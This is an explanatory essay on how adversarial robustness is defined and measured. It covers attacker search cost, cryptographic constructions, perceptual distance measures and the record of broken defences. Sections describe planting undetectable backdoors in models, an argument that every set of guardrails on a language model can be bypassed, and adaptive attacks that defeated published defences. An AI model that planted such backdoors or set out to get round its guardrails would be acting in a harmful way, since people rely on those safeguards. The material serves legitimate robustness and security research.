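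Webb and colleagues leave the distribution to the user, who can also give more weight to the errors that would do the most damage. Wang and colleagues object that users rarely know the right distribution. They define robustness as the lowest share of correct answers under any distribution in a permitted set, and train a small network to look for the distribution that produces it. They tried this on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 16/255, counting only images that the networks classified correctly to begin with:

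| Perturbations | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% | 94.94% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 92.42% |
| Learned distribution | 76.29% | 86.84% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 0.00% |

ResNet18 is the more robust network under uniform or Gaussian noise, and ResNet50 is the more robust under the learned distribution.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is lower than the figures for ordinary noise, but it may not be close to the true minimum. In their tests on ResNet18, 84.17% of answers were correct under a distribution that could adapt to each image, and 73.25% under one that was the same for all images. The adaptive kind should do at least as much harm as the fixed kind, so the search evidently missed more harmful distributions.

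The result also depends on which distributions are permitted. Wang and colleagues prove that if the set includes every distribution within the radius, even those that always produce the same perturbation, the lowest share of correct answers equals worst-case robustness. To get a different result, the user has to exclude some distributions as unrealistic, which requires knowing what kinds of perturbation the system will encounter.

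## Robustness as the cost of finding an adversarial input

Robust accuracy, error-region risk and probabilistic robustness depend on where a model's errors lie and how common they are. Carlini and Wagner's definition requires a measure of how difficult the errors are to find, which none of these three provides.

To take that requirement literally, fix a budget T for the attacker, in computing time, queries, hours or dollars, and a tolerated chance of success δ. A model is then robust if

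Pr [ A finds an adversarial input ] ≤ δ for every attacker A whose budget is at most T

The choice of δ has to reflect how many people will try. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

### Existence, rarity and search cost

Suppose two models each take a string of 64 bits, and each is wrong on exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible strings. Model A's score is the number of bits that match a fixed 64-bit string, and it errs only if all 64 match. Model B computes a cryptographic hash of the input, which nobody knows how to reverse, and errs only if the hash equals a value stored in the model, much as a login program checks a password.

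An attacker who tries strings at random, without repeats, needs about 2⁶³ tries on average for either model, which takes about 290 years at a billion tries per second. But an attacker who can read model A's weights can find the string with a single gradient, because the sign of each slope gives the preferred bit. Even an attacker who sees only the scores needs at most 65 queries, one for the starting string and one to test each bit. Neither method works on model B, because changing one bit of the string scrambles the whole hash. The two models have the same number of errors and the same error rate, but finding an error in model B takes about 10¹⁷ times as many queries.

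Common errors always take little computation to find. If a share μ of the allowed inputs are errors, random sampling finds one after 1/μ tries on average. Rare errors can be easy or hard to find. The network that Robey and colleagues trained on random perturbations has rare errors that are easy to find. Until 2019, it was an open question whether a classifier could have nearby errors that are hard to find.

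### Errors that exist but that nobody can find

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) borrows its definition of robustness from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game. A challenger trains a model, draws a fresh input x with label y, and gives both to the attacker, who may also query the model and draw more examples. The attacker returns an altered input x′ and wins if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and the model gives x′ a label other than y. The model may also refuse to label an input, which counts as catching the attacker if the input was altered and as an error if it was not.

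The definition lets the attacker's computation grow as any fixed power of the input length n, rather than setting T to a particular number. The attacker's success may exceed a stated risk only by an amount that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every c. A claim of robustness under this definition is easy to refute, because anyone with a working attack can play the game and win.

Their construction relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. If certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody without the secret key can sign a new message in feasible time.

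Take any classifier that does well on ordinary inputs and badly under attack, such as one with a 5% error rate that an attacker can raise to 90% by changing up to 10 bits. Now change the task so that every input comes with a signature. The new classifier refuses any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise returns the old classifier's answer. Altering only the signature doesn't change the old classifier's answer, and altering any other part of the input requires forging a matching signature.

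If one pair of keys served the whole task, the learner would need the public key in addition to the training examples, and only the holder of the secret key could produce more examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new pair for every input and attach the public key to it. But an attacker could replace the attached key with one of their own and sign anything. To prevent this, they store the key in an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that a reader can recover the original after many changes.

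Suppose a signature has 512 bits, the encoded key has 10,000, and the code can correct any 1,000 errors. The attacker may change up to 1,000 bits, which is too few to replace the key. With unlimited computing power, the attacker makes the 10 changes that fool the old classifier, tries every possible signature until one is valid, and writes it in with at most 512 further changes. This succeeds at least 90% of the time. An attacker with realistic computing power succeeds about 5% of the time, the old classifier's ordinary error rate, even though adversarial inputs still exist well within the allowed distance.

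A second construction does without refusals. Each input carries many copies of one signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid and 0 if none is. Turning a 1 into a 0 means spoiling every copy, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes one forgery. The risk is therefore close to zero against a realistic attacker and one half against an unlimited one. (One could object that an input with a valid signature ought to be labelled 1, so that the classifier is right. The forgery counts as an error because Garg and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original's label.)

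They also prove that some such computational hardness is necessary. One can write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when there is an adversarial input within b bits of x. If unlimited attackers do noticeably better than realistic ones, one can generate formulas that almost always have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient program can find. So if problems in NP were easy on average, the difficulty of finding adversarial inputs could offer no protection beyond what their non-existence already gives.

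Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their task is artificial, and leave open whether natural problems such as image classification can have the same property. The construction also depends heavily on the attacker having to stay near a given input. An attacker who may submit any input can generate a pair of keys, pick an input that the old classifier gets wrong, and sign it. The signatures would therefore give no protection against most of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

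### Errors that only a key holder can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures for the opposite purpose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it reverse any decision by changing a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

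In their simpler construction, the company adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature. On ordinary applications the signature is invalid and the component does nothing. When the signature is valid, the component determines the model's output. The company can sign an application in a moment with its secret key, but nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if they have the complete code. Collecting other people's doctored applications doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one message.

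The bank could still read the code and notice a signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that multiplies the input by randomly drawn weights, takes the cosines of the results and combines them. The company draws the weights from a doctored distribution, chosen so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Telling the doctored weights from ordinary ones would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. But the same secret vector works for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can steal the vector by subtracting one version from the other.

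Suppose a future training method always produces perfectly robust models, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor of the second kind in that method. Then no feasible test can distinguish a model with no adversarial inputs from one that has an adversarial input near every input. An efficient program that never issues a false robustness certificate can't certify the backdoored model. Since it can't tell the two models apart, it must nearly always fail to certify the robust one as well.

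Goldwasser and colleagues have proved the stronger kind of undetectability only for two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, and they leave open whether such backdoors survive further training. They also describe a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor: averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, as in randomised smoothing, which cancels the effect of changes much smaller than the noise. A company planting a backdoor can design it to use larger changes if it knows the noise level in advance.

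The company therefore needs only a fraction of a second to find an adversarial input to the loan model, while the bank could search the same model for centuries without finding one. A value of T describes the model only if we also specify what the searcher knows.

### Why attacking is easier than defending

Attackers can usually find an adversarial input even when nobody has planted a weakness in the network. Marro and Lombardi (2023) offer an explanation from complexity theory in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. An attacker needs to find one allowed input that the network labels differently, and can check each candidate by running the network once. Someone training a robust network needs to find weights under which every allowed input keeps its label, and checking even one set of weights requires solving the attacker's problem.

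Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking a network of ReLU neurons is NP-complete, like the verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied. Training such a network to be robust, even around a single input, is complete for a larger class called Σ₂ᵖ. If a widely believed conjecture is true, Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

The advantage reverses if the defender checks each input when it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's proof-of-concept defence, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags it if any point within ε has a different label. If an attacker changes the label by moving x to a point x′ at most ε away, Counter-Attack flags x′ because x is within ε of it and has a different label. An attacker with a larger radius has to find an input that has the wrong label and shares that label with every point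 within ε. Finding such an input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whereas running the defence is only NP-hard.

Counter-Attack would also flag many unperturbed inputs on current networks. Based on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255, it would flag at least 94% of unperturbed images with the undefended network and at least 43% with Madry's. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend it as a complement to robust training.

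These worst-case results show that some ReLU networks are hard to attack, but these may not include any that people train. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every randomly drawn case, and NP-completeness doesn't guarantee that. Marro and Lombardi's own experiment suggests that ordinary networks are easy to attack. On about 4,500 images and some very small networks, they compared seven quick attacks with a solver that finds the nearest adversarial input exactly. The best of the quick attacks typically came within 2% to 5% of the exact minimum distance. The full comparison took about 45,000 hours of processor time, while a lighter version of the quick attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer and did about as well.

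### A program that already contains the answer

The budgeted definition covers every attacker, and an attacker can be any program. If a photograph has an adversarial version within the radius for a fixed model, some program already contains that altered photograph and prints it. This program runs almost instantly, however strong the cryptography. A program can also store altered versions of a whole test set, since 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images take up only about 31 megabytes. For a fixed model and fixed test images, the definition is therefore satisfied only if no adversarial versions exist within the radius, so it no longer separates how hard they are to find from whether they exist.

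Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the test input and its keys at random after fixing the attacker, because no program of reasonable size can store an answer for every input it might receive. Goldwasser and colleagues also draw the backdoor key at random. But once a backdoored model exists, there is also a short program that contains its key and can change the model's decision on any application. The bank is protected from outsiders only because they don't know which program it is.

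Cryptographers already had this problem with hash functions. SHA-1, for example, turns a string of practically any length into 160 bits. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same hash, and a hash function is collision-resistant if collisions are infeasible to find. There are more strings than hashes, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. In *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Rogaway (2006) explains that people who call a hash function collision-resistant really mean that no efficient algorithm "known to man" outputs a collision. That condition seems impossible to express in mathematics.

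The traditional solution is to define a large family of hash functions, pick one at random with a key, and require the attacker's program to work for the random choice. Rogaway finds this artificial, because the designers of SHA-1 never said they picked it at random. He prefers to leave "collision-resistant" undefined and change how the theorems are stated. A conventional theorem states that if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, an efficient collision-finder exists. This is trivially true for a fixed hash function, because the collision-finder always exists. Rogaway's theorems instead give an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision, so anyone who knows an attack also knows how to find a collision.

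One of his examples is signing a document by signing its hash. Suppose someone has a program that forges a signature on a new document after seeing signatures on others. If the new document has the same hash as an earlier one, the two documents are a collision. If its hash is new, the program has broken the underlying signature scheme. The recipe is to run the program and compare the hashes. Nobody can forge the signatures as long as nobody can find a collision or break the underlying scheme.

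Rogaway doesn't discuss machine learning, so applying his analysis to classifiers is an extrapolation. The counterpart of a random key would be a claim about a training method, that no attacker fixed in advance can beat a freshly trained network. This protection is weaker than it sounds because Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool others, so a stored list of adversarial images might still work after retraining. People also depend on one particular trained network, which attackers can study for months.

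Applied to classifiers, Rogaway's recipe would turn any successful attack into a solution to a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. In Garg and colleagues' proof, for example, anyone who fools their classifier more often than its ordinary error rate allows has forged a signature. Without such a proof, the claim that a model's adversarial inputs are hard to find rests on people having looked for them without success.

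A claim of this kind also needs a date. Rogaway mentions a series of successful attacks on well-known hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-1, in the years before he wrote. A claim about a fixed classifier can become outdated even faster, because once somebody publishes an adversarial input, everyone else only has to copy it.

### A proof that some prompt always works

Developers of language models try to prevent harmful answers with guardrails, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and running separate programs that check inputs and outputs. Vassilev (2026), a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved.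 If that statement is added as an axiom, the larger set leaves another one unproved. In NIST's account of the proof, guardrails take the place of the axioms, so developers can add a guardrail against each prompt that gets through, but some other prompt will always get through the larger set.

The result has to assume that the system stays useful, because a system that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Its implications for prompts of limited length are also less clear. Gödel's theorem concerns infinitely many statements, but a deployed model accepts only finitely many prompts. Its developers could in principle approve them one by one, though in practice there are far too many.

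Even if one accepts the proof in full, it shows only that a bypass exists. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) adds that an attacker only needs to find the prompt, but finding it may be trivial or may take 2⁶³ tries. NIST connects the proof with a move to continuous monitoring and updating. Under that approach, defenders can still try to make bypasses hard to find and quick to repair, so the useful measure of a guardrail is how hard it is to get past.

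### Is a high search cost enough?

On a stricter view, one may call a system safe only after proving that no adversarial input exists. Garg and colleagues note that researchers who work on certificates assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who finds every adversarial input within the radius. Such an attacker is unrealistic, but a proof against one remains valid if computers get faster, someone discovers a better search method or a secret key leaks. It also covers attackers whose abilities nobody can estimate, such as an AI system that learns during training to exploit the model scoring it, an example from FAR.AI.

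Proofs that no adversarial input exists are rarely available for the inputs that matter. Garg and colleagues point out that perturbations larger than the certified radius can still fool a classifier while the picture looks the same to a person. If Vassilev is right, it is impossible to prove that a guardrail has no bypass. But a defense can be useful even when a successful attack exists. Banks and governments rely on short encryption keys, although a short key can't protect a long message from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

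In encryption, though, each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost none for the user, so designers can make that search require billions of times more computation than anyone has. No known setting makes adversarial inputs to a trained network similarly hard to find. If a skilled team needs a week to find an adversarial input, a search method ten times faster cuts this to less than a day. The same speedup in trying keys would weaken a 128-bit key by little more than three bits.

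## What should "close" mean?

A good measure of closeness must meet two conditions: close inputs share a true label, and inputs with the same meaning are close. If the first fails, the test can count a model's correct answers as errors. If the second fails, the test leaves out changes that nobody would notice, so a model can score well even if those changes easily fool it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, use a similar pair of conditions and argue that ℓp norms meet neither.

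### The one-pixel shift

Take a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels that is black on the left and white on the right, and move the vertical edge between the two halves one pixel to the left. One column of 32 pixels changes from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same. A viewer would hardly notice, but the distances are

ℓ∞ = 1

ℓ2 = √(32 × 1²) ≈ 5.7

An ℓ∞ distance of 1 is the largest possible, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. A radius large enough to include the shifted edge would therefore include every possible image. Labels become meaningless well before that point because, as Madry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

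The ℓ2 distance is little better. Changing all 1,024 pixels by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, and the shift gives more than five times that. Replacing a picture with plain grey can be a smaller change than the shift. If the pixel values of a dull photograph have a standard deviation of 0.15, replacing them all with their mean gives an ℓ2 distance of 32 × 0.15, or 4.8.

The same is true of real photographs. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting most images by one pixel is a large change in any ℓp norm. Sharif and colleagues measured two small colour photographs that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly to fool a network. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the ℓ2 distance from the original was at least 15.83.

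### What people see

Sharif and colleagues also tested the first condition, with 399 people recruited online. Each person labelled 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and others saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Measure, dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
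|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns differ greatly although the changes are about equally large, so whether a picture keeps its label depends on which pixels change and in which direction, as well as on distance. One of the researchers edited the digits by hand, and people were nearly as confident in their answers for the edited digits (4.19 on a five-point scale) as for the originals (4.47).

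The two CIFAR-10 rows are weaker evidence against current practice than they seem. The ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 change of 6 is more than three times the length of an 8/255 change to every number in the image. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no accepted limit in the literature, and they concede that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller radii. The evidence from the digits is harder to dismiss, since a published attack had changed about as many pixels.

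Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found a way to test every ℓp norm at once. If a perturbation changes s values by an amount a each, its size is

a × s^(1/p)

Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same ℓp norm for every p. If some ℓp norm matched human vision, people would start to notice both at the same amount of change. The researchers asked people to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see it, and kept the answers of the 42 who passed their attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the median answer was 62 levels out of 255 for 288 scattered red values but only 37 for 288 red values around the eyes, a difference that no ℓp norm can account for.

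Of all the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm was the best approximation, but it is rarely used, and even it varied a good deal from one kind of perturbation to another. The experiment used only three photographs, and it measured when people notice a change, not when the correct label changes. People can notice red specks around a cat's eyes and still correctly label the image a cat. The result therefore counts mainly against using a norm to define invisible changes, and less against Goodfellow's use of one to copy labels from nearby originals.

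### How the usual radii came about

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured perturbations with ℓp norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

The radii have spread in much the same way. Madry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) listed both as typical. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still justifies 8/255 by its similarity to "all previous works".

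For MNIST, there is at least a rough argument for counting a change of 0.3 per pixel as close. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to 0 or 1. After a change of 0.3, the ink is still at about 0.7 or above and the background at about 0.3 or below, so a program can recover the digit by rounding. Rounding no longer works when the change reaches 0.5. But people don't read by rounding, and the human study by Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of 0.3 could change the label people gave a digit.

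Goodfellow also argues for using ℓ∞ on these digits by comparing a 7 and a 9. These are the closest two digits from different classes in ℓ1, excluding the 1s, many of which look like 7s. The ℓ2 distance between them is 3.21. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 gives a speckled 7 at an ℓ2 distance of 8.4 from the original, so an ℓ2 radius that included it would also include the 9. In ℓ∞, the speckled 7 is 0.3 away and the 9 is 0.996 away, so a radius between those values includes the speckled 7 and excludes the 9. Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better than ℓ∞ in other examples.

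Researchers justify 8/255 on CIFAR-10 by looking at images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) assumes that changes of up to 8/255 never alter an image's true label, but uses 4/255 for photographs of house numbers, because many have so little contrast that small changes are visible. *SORA* uses 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing their true labels. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judges a change of 16/255 to CIFAR-10 images barely detectable, and finds the class hard to recognise only at 30/255.

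This seems to conflict with the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues reported no longer clearly matched their labels at 8/255. The difference probably arises because those images came from attacks on an unusually robust network. Faint patterns can fool a weak network without changing what the picture shows, but an attack on a robust one may have to change it. If so, a radius that seems too small to change what today's pictures show may prove too large as networks improve.

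One could also set a separate radius for each image. Sharif and colleagues consider this, but it would require either an automatic way to choose each radius, which nobody had, or a person to judge every image.

### Moving pixels instead of repainting them

The one-pixel shift suggests defining closeness by movement. For rotations and shifts, the allowed set is

U(x) = all versions of x rotated by an angle θ and shifted by (a, b), with |θ| ≤ Θ, |a| ≤ k and |b| ≤ k

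where Θ and k are the chosen limits. With whole-degree rotations up to 10° and whole-pixel shifts up to 3, there are 21 × 7 × 7 = 1,029 versions of each image, few enough for a computer to try them all. The true label is safe as long as the limits are small. But the set leaves out every other harmless change, including the faint pattern on the panda.

Sharif and colleagues explain why combining measures doesn't solve the problem. If the allowed set contains every image that is close under either measure, it contains every label-changing image that either one allows. If it contains only images that are close under both, it leaves out every harmless change that either one rules out.

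The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, covers movement of any shape. It treats brightness as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

W(x, x′) = the minimum, over all plans γ, of the sum of γ(a, b) × |a − b|

Here γ(a, b) is the amount moved from a to b. Suppose an image shows one white vertical line on black. Whether the line moves by one column or by ten, 64 pixels change and the ℓ2 distance is 8. The Wasserstein distance per unit of brightness is 1 for the one-column move and 10 for the ten-column move, which is much closer to how a viewer would describe the two changes.

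It can still let label changes through, since closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8 means moving only a little ink a short way. It also did badly in Sen and colleagues' experiment. On the cat photograph, a change to every pixel had to reach a far larger Wasserstein distance before people noticed it than a change to a small rectangle did. (They used a one-dimensional version, so a version that tracks positions across the picture might do better.)

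Another candidate is structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality that multiplies comparisons of brightness, contrast and local structure. Identical images score 1. Sharif and colleagues give examples where SSIM fails both conditions. A picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy score only 0.36. Pictures of two different animals score 0.89, which is higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

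### Distances that a network has learned

Since no simple formula matches human vision, some researchers take the distance from a trained network. LPIPS, a widely used distance of this kind, feeds both images into an image classifier and compares the values inside it. In its simplest form,

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂

where φ(x) is the list of the network's internal values for image x, suitably scaled. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) cites work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who used LPIPS to define the allowed set in adversarial training, and by Kireev and colleagues, who found that it tracks the severity of common image corruptions better than ℓ2 does.

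Such a distance even permits certificates of robustness. Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest stored example. If an image is 3 away from the nearest "cat" and at least 5 away from every example with another label, moving it by less than 1 can't change the answer. This follows from the triangle inequality, which holds for LPIPS in the form above because it is an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of numbers.

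But φ is itself a neural network, and adversarial inputs are a problem because networks react strongly to changes that people can't see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already said, in a passage that Sharif and colleagues quote, that adversarial inputs are disappointing for anyone who hoped to measure perceptual distance with a network's features.

The circularity is easiest to see when the classifier and the distance share the same φ. Let the classifier's score be w · φ(x), with a positive score meaning "cat". Then

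|score(x′) − score(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ × d(x, x′)

Suppose distance is measured between outputs of φ. If ‖w‖ = 10 and a photograph scores 30, no image within a distance of 3 can change the answer, whatever faults φ has. The model is robust by definition, because when a faint pattern causes an error in φ, the measured distance grows with the error and the altered photograph is no longer in the allowed set.

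Sen and colleagues' results show the size of this effect. They measured distance with the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier from Google, and compared changes to a photograph of a macaw that people could only just see. Scattered red dots had a median distance of 1.8. A perturbation designed to fool that same network had a median distance of 13.6. With a radius of 5, the test would exclude just the kind of image it was meant to catch. (LPIPS uses more than one layer, so its numbers would differ.)

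A distance can also be small between pictures that look different. Jacobsen and colleagues made pictures that looked like one photograph but received exactly the same probabilities as another, so a measure based on those probabilities would put each picture at zero distance from the second photograph.

Using one network for the classifier and another for the distance helps only partly, because images that fool one network often fool others. One could also train the distance network φ to resist adversarial inputs, but that training requires a definition of which inputs are close, which φ was meant to provide.

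### Text

Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token is either replaced or left alone. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives this as one reason definitions from image research are hard to apply to text.

The simplest measure for text is edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "The treatment is now safe" and "The treatment is not safe" have opposite meanings but an edit distance of 1, while "Doctors no longer consider the therapy dangerous" means nearly the same as the first but is dozens of edits away. Edit distance works for typing errors, which readers mostly correct without noticing, but for little else.

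Synonym substitution lets the attacker replace each word with one from a list of near-equivalents. If a sentence has ten words with four substitutes each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, versions of it. But whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence. "Chilly" can replace "cold" in "a cold reply" but not in "she caught a cold". Small shifts in meaning also add up. If each replacement has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, independently of the others, five replacements preserve it only 77% of the time. And swapping words one for one can't produce most paraphrases, which change the order and number of words.

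Sentence embeddings can in principle handle paraphrases. A network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, u or v, and the similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may still get very similar lists. The measure also has the same circularity as LPIPS, because an attacker can look for a sentence that misleads both the embedding network and the model under test. So a cautious evaluator has to ask people whether the altered sentences still mean the same thing.

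### Does robustness under one measure carry over to others?

The choice of measure matters partly because robustness under one measure guarantees very little robustness under another. A perturbation's ℓ∞ size is never larger than its ℓ2 size, so a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 also withstands every ℓ2 change up to 8/255, but this is only about 0.03, which is tiny in ℓ2. Guarantees in ℓ2, such as the certificates from randomised smoothing, also weaken when converted to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only about 2.3/255 in ℓ∞.

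Real networks often do better than this minimum. Madry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained only against ℓ∞ changes, was still fairly accurate under ℓ2 changes of 4.5, which are large enough that some of the pictures could confuse a person. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* likewise finds that training against ℓ∞ changes is surprisingly effective against other ℓp norms. These results may overstate robustness, especially on MNIST, where training can leave the adversarial inputs in place but spoil the gradients that an ℓ2 attack follows to find them.

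Robustness carries over less well to changes that aren't small in any norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites evidence that networks made robust to ℓ∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts, and argues that no single, easily defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough. Adversarial training can even hurt performance, as Ford and colleagues found when they tested strong changes in contrast.

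Robustness to one set of perturbations may not carry over to another, even when only the radius differs. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained for one radius perform substantially worse when the attacker uses another, and proposes a network that takes the radius as an additional input. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests networks separately under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and under common corruptions, with 23 types of perturbation on six datasets. All of these perturbations are synthetic, so it remains an open question whether robustness to them carries over to changes that occur in the world.

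### The case for an imperfect measure

Hardly anyone defends ℓp norms as a model of human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance measure perfectly captures similarity as humans perceive it, and left finding a better one to others. Madry and colleagues called broader notions of perceptual similarity an important research direction.

The main argument for using a norm and a radius is still that they make claims easy to check. Carlini and colleagues add that without a precise statement of what the attacker may do, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If a defence is said to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, and someone fools it with a change that is larger in ℓ2 but small in ℓ∞, they have learned something useful about the defence but have not refuted the claim.

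A perfectly faithful measure, by contrast, is easy to define but useless. Let the distance be 0 if two inputs mean the same thing and 1 if they don't. This meets both conditions, but calculating it requires already knowing what every altered input means, which measuring distance was supposed to make unnecessary. A panel of people could judge the inputs instead, but an attack that takes 100 steps on each of 10,000 test images would need a million judgements. At five seconds each, testing one model would take nearly 1,400 hours of work, and a different panel might give different answers.

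This is a good reason to use norms for comparing defences, but it doesn't justify treating a score at 8/255 as a model's accuracy on all images that look the same to people. Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with human subjects alongside the known measures. Relabelling only the images that fooled the model, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, is practical but fixes only half of the problem. People can discard an altered image whose true label has changed, but they never see the image with the shifted edge, because it was too far from the original for the search to consider.

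## Does a failed search show that adversarial inputs are hard to find?

When a search for adversarial inputs finds nothing, there may be few to find, or the search may have been poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one working attack to defeat a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

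### The record since 2017

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew about them, five of the ten gave no protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attack that took the detector into account succeeded every time, and its changes were only about 10% larger on average.

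A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks and none backed by a proof. Seven made the network's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy. Madry's adversarial training remained partly effective, with 47% of answers correct under attack, and AutoAttack later gave an only slightly lower figure.

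In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented thirteen more defences. This time the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but those attacks were incomplete. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 re-evaluation by Nasr and others that bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, although the original reports had found almost no successful attacks.

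These counts don't give the failure rate of defences in general, because researchers tend to attack defences they expect to break. The nine conference papers come closest to a fair sample, since Athalye and colleagues included every defence from the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Even in that sample, most of the claims were wrong, although all nine papers had passed expert review.

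### How much a failed attack proves

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. Suppose a share π of new defences are truly robust, and a given test finds nothing wrong with a share β of the weak ones. If the test never finds fault with a robust defence, then

Pr [ robust, given that the attack failed ] = π / (π + (1 − π) × β)

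Suppose the prior probability π that a defence is robust is 20%. If a standard attack fails to break 80% of weak defences, its failure raises that probability to only 24%. If a careful adaptive attack fails to break 10% of them, its failure raises the probability to 71%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two reports of "no successful attack" can differ so much as evidence of robustness.

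Nobody knows β for a new defence, but researchers can check whether an attack works at all. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any new attack on defences that others have already broken and on models built to be weak. They also think evaluations without adaptive attacks are of very limited use, because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences. An attack may therefore fail on a new defence only because nobody has adapted it to that defence.

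### Results in the wrong order

Some failed searches leave visible signs. If one attacker can do everything that another can and more, a model's true robust accuracy against the first can't be higher than against the second. When a published evaluation reports higher robustness against the stronger attacker, the search on that attacker's behalf must have missed something. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of this kind:

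- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient search finds none.
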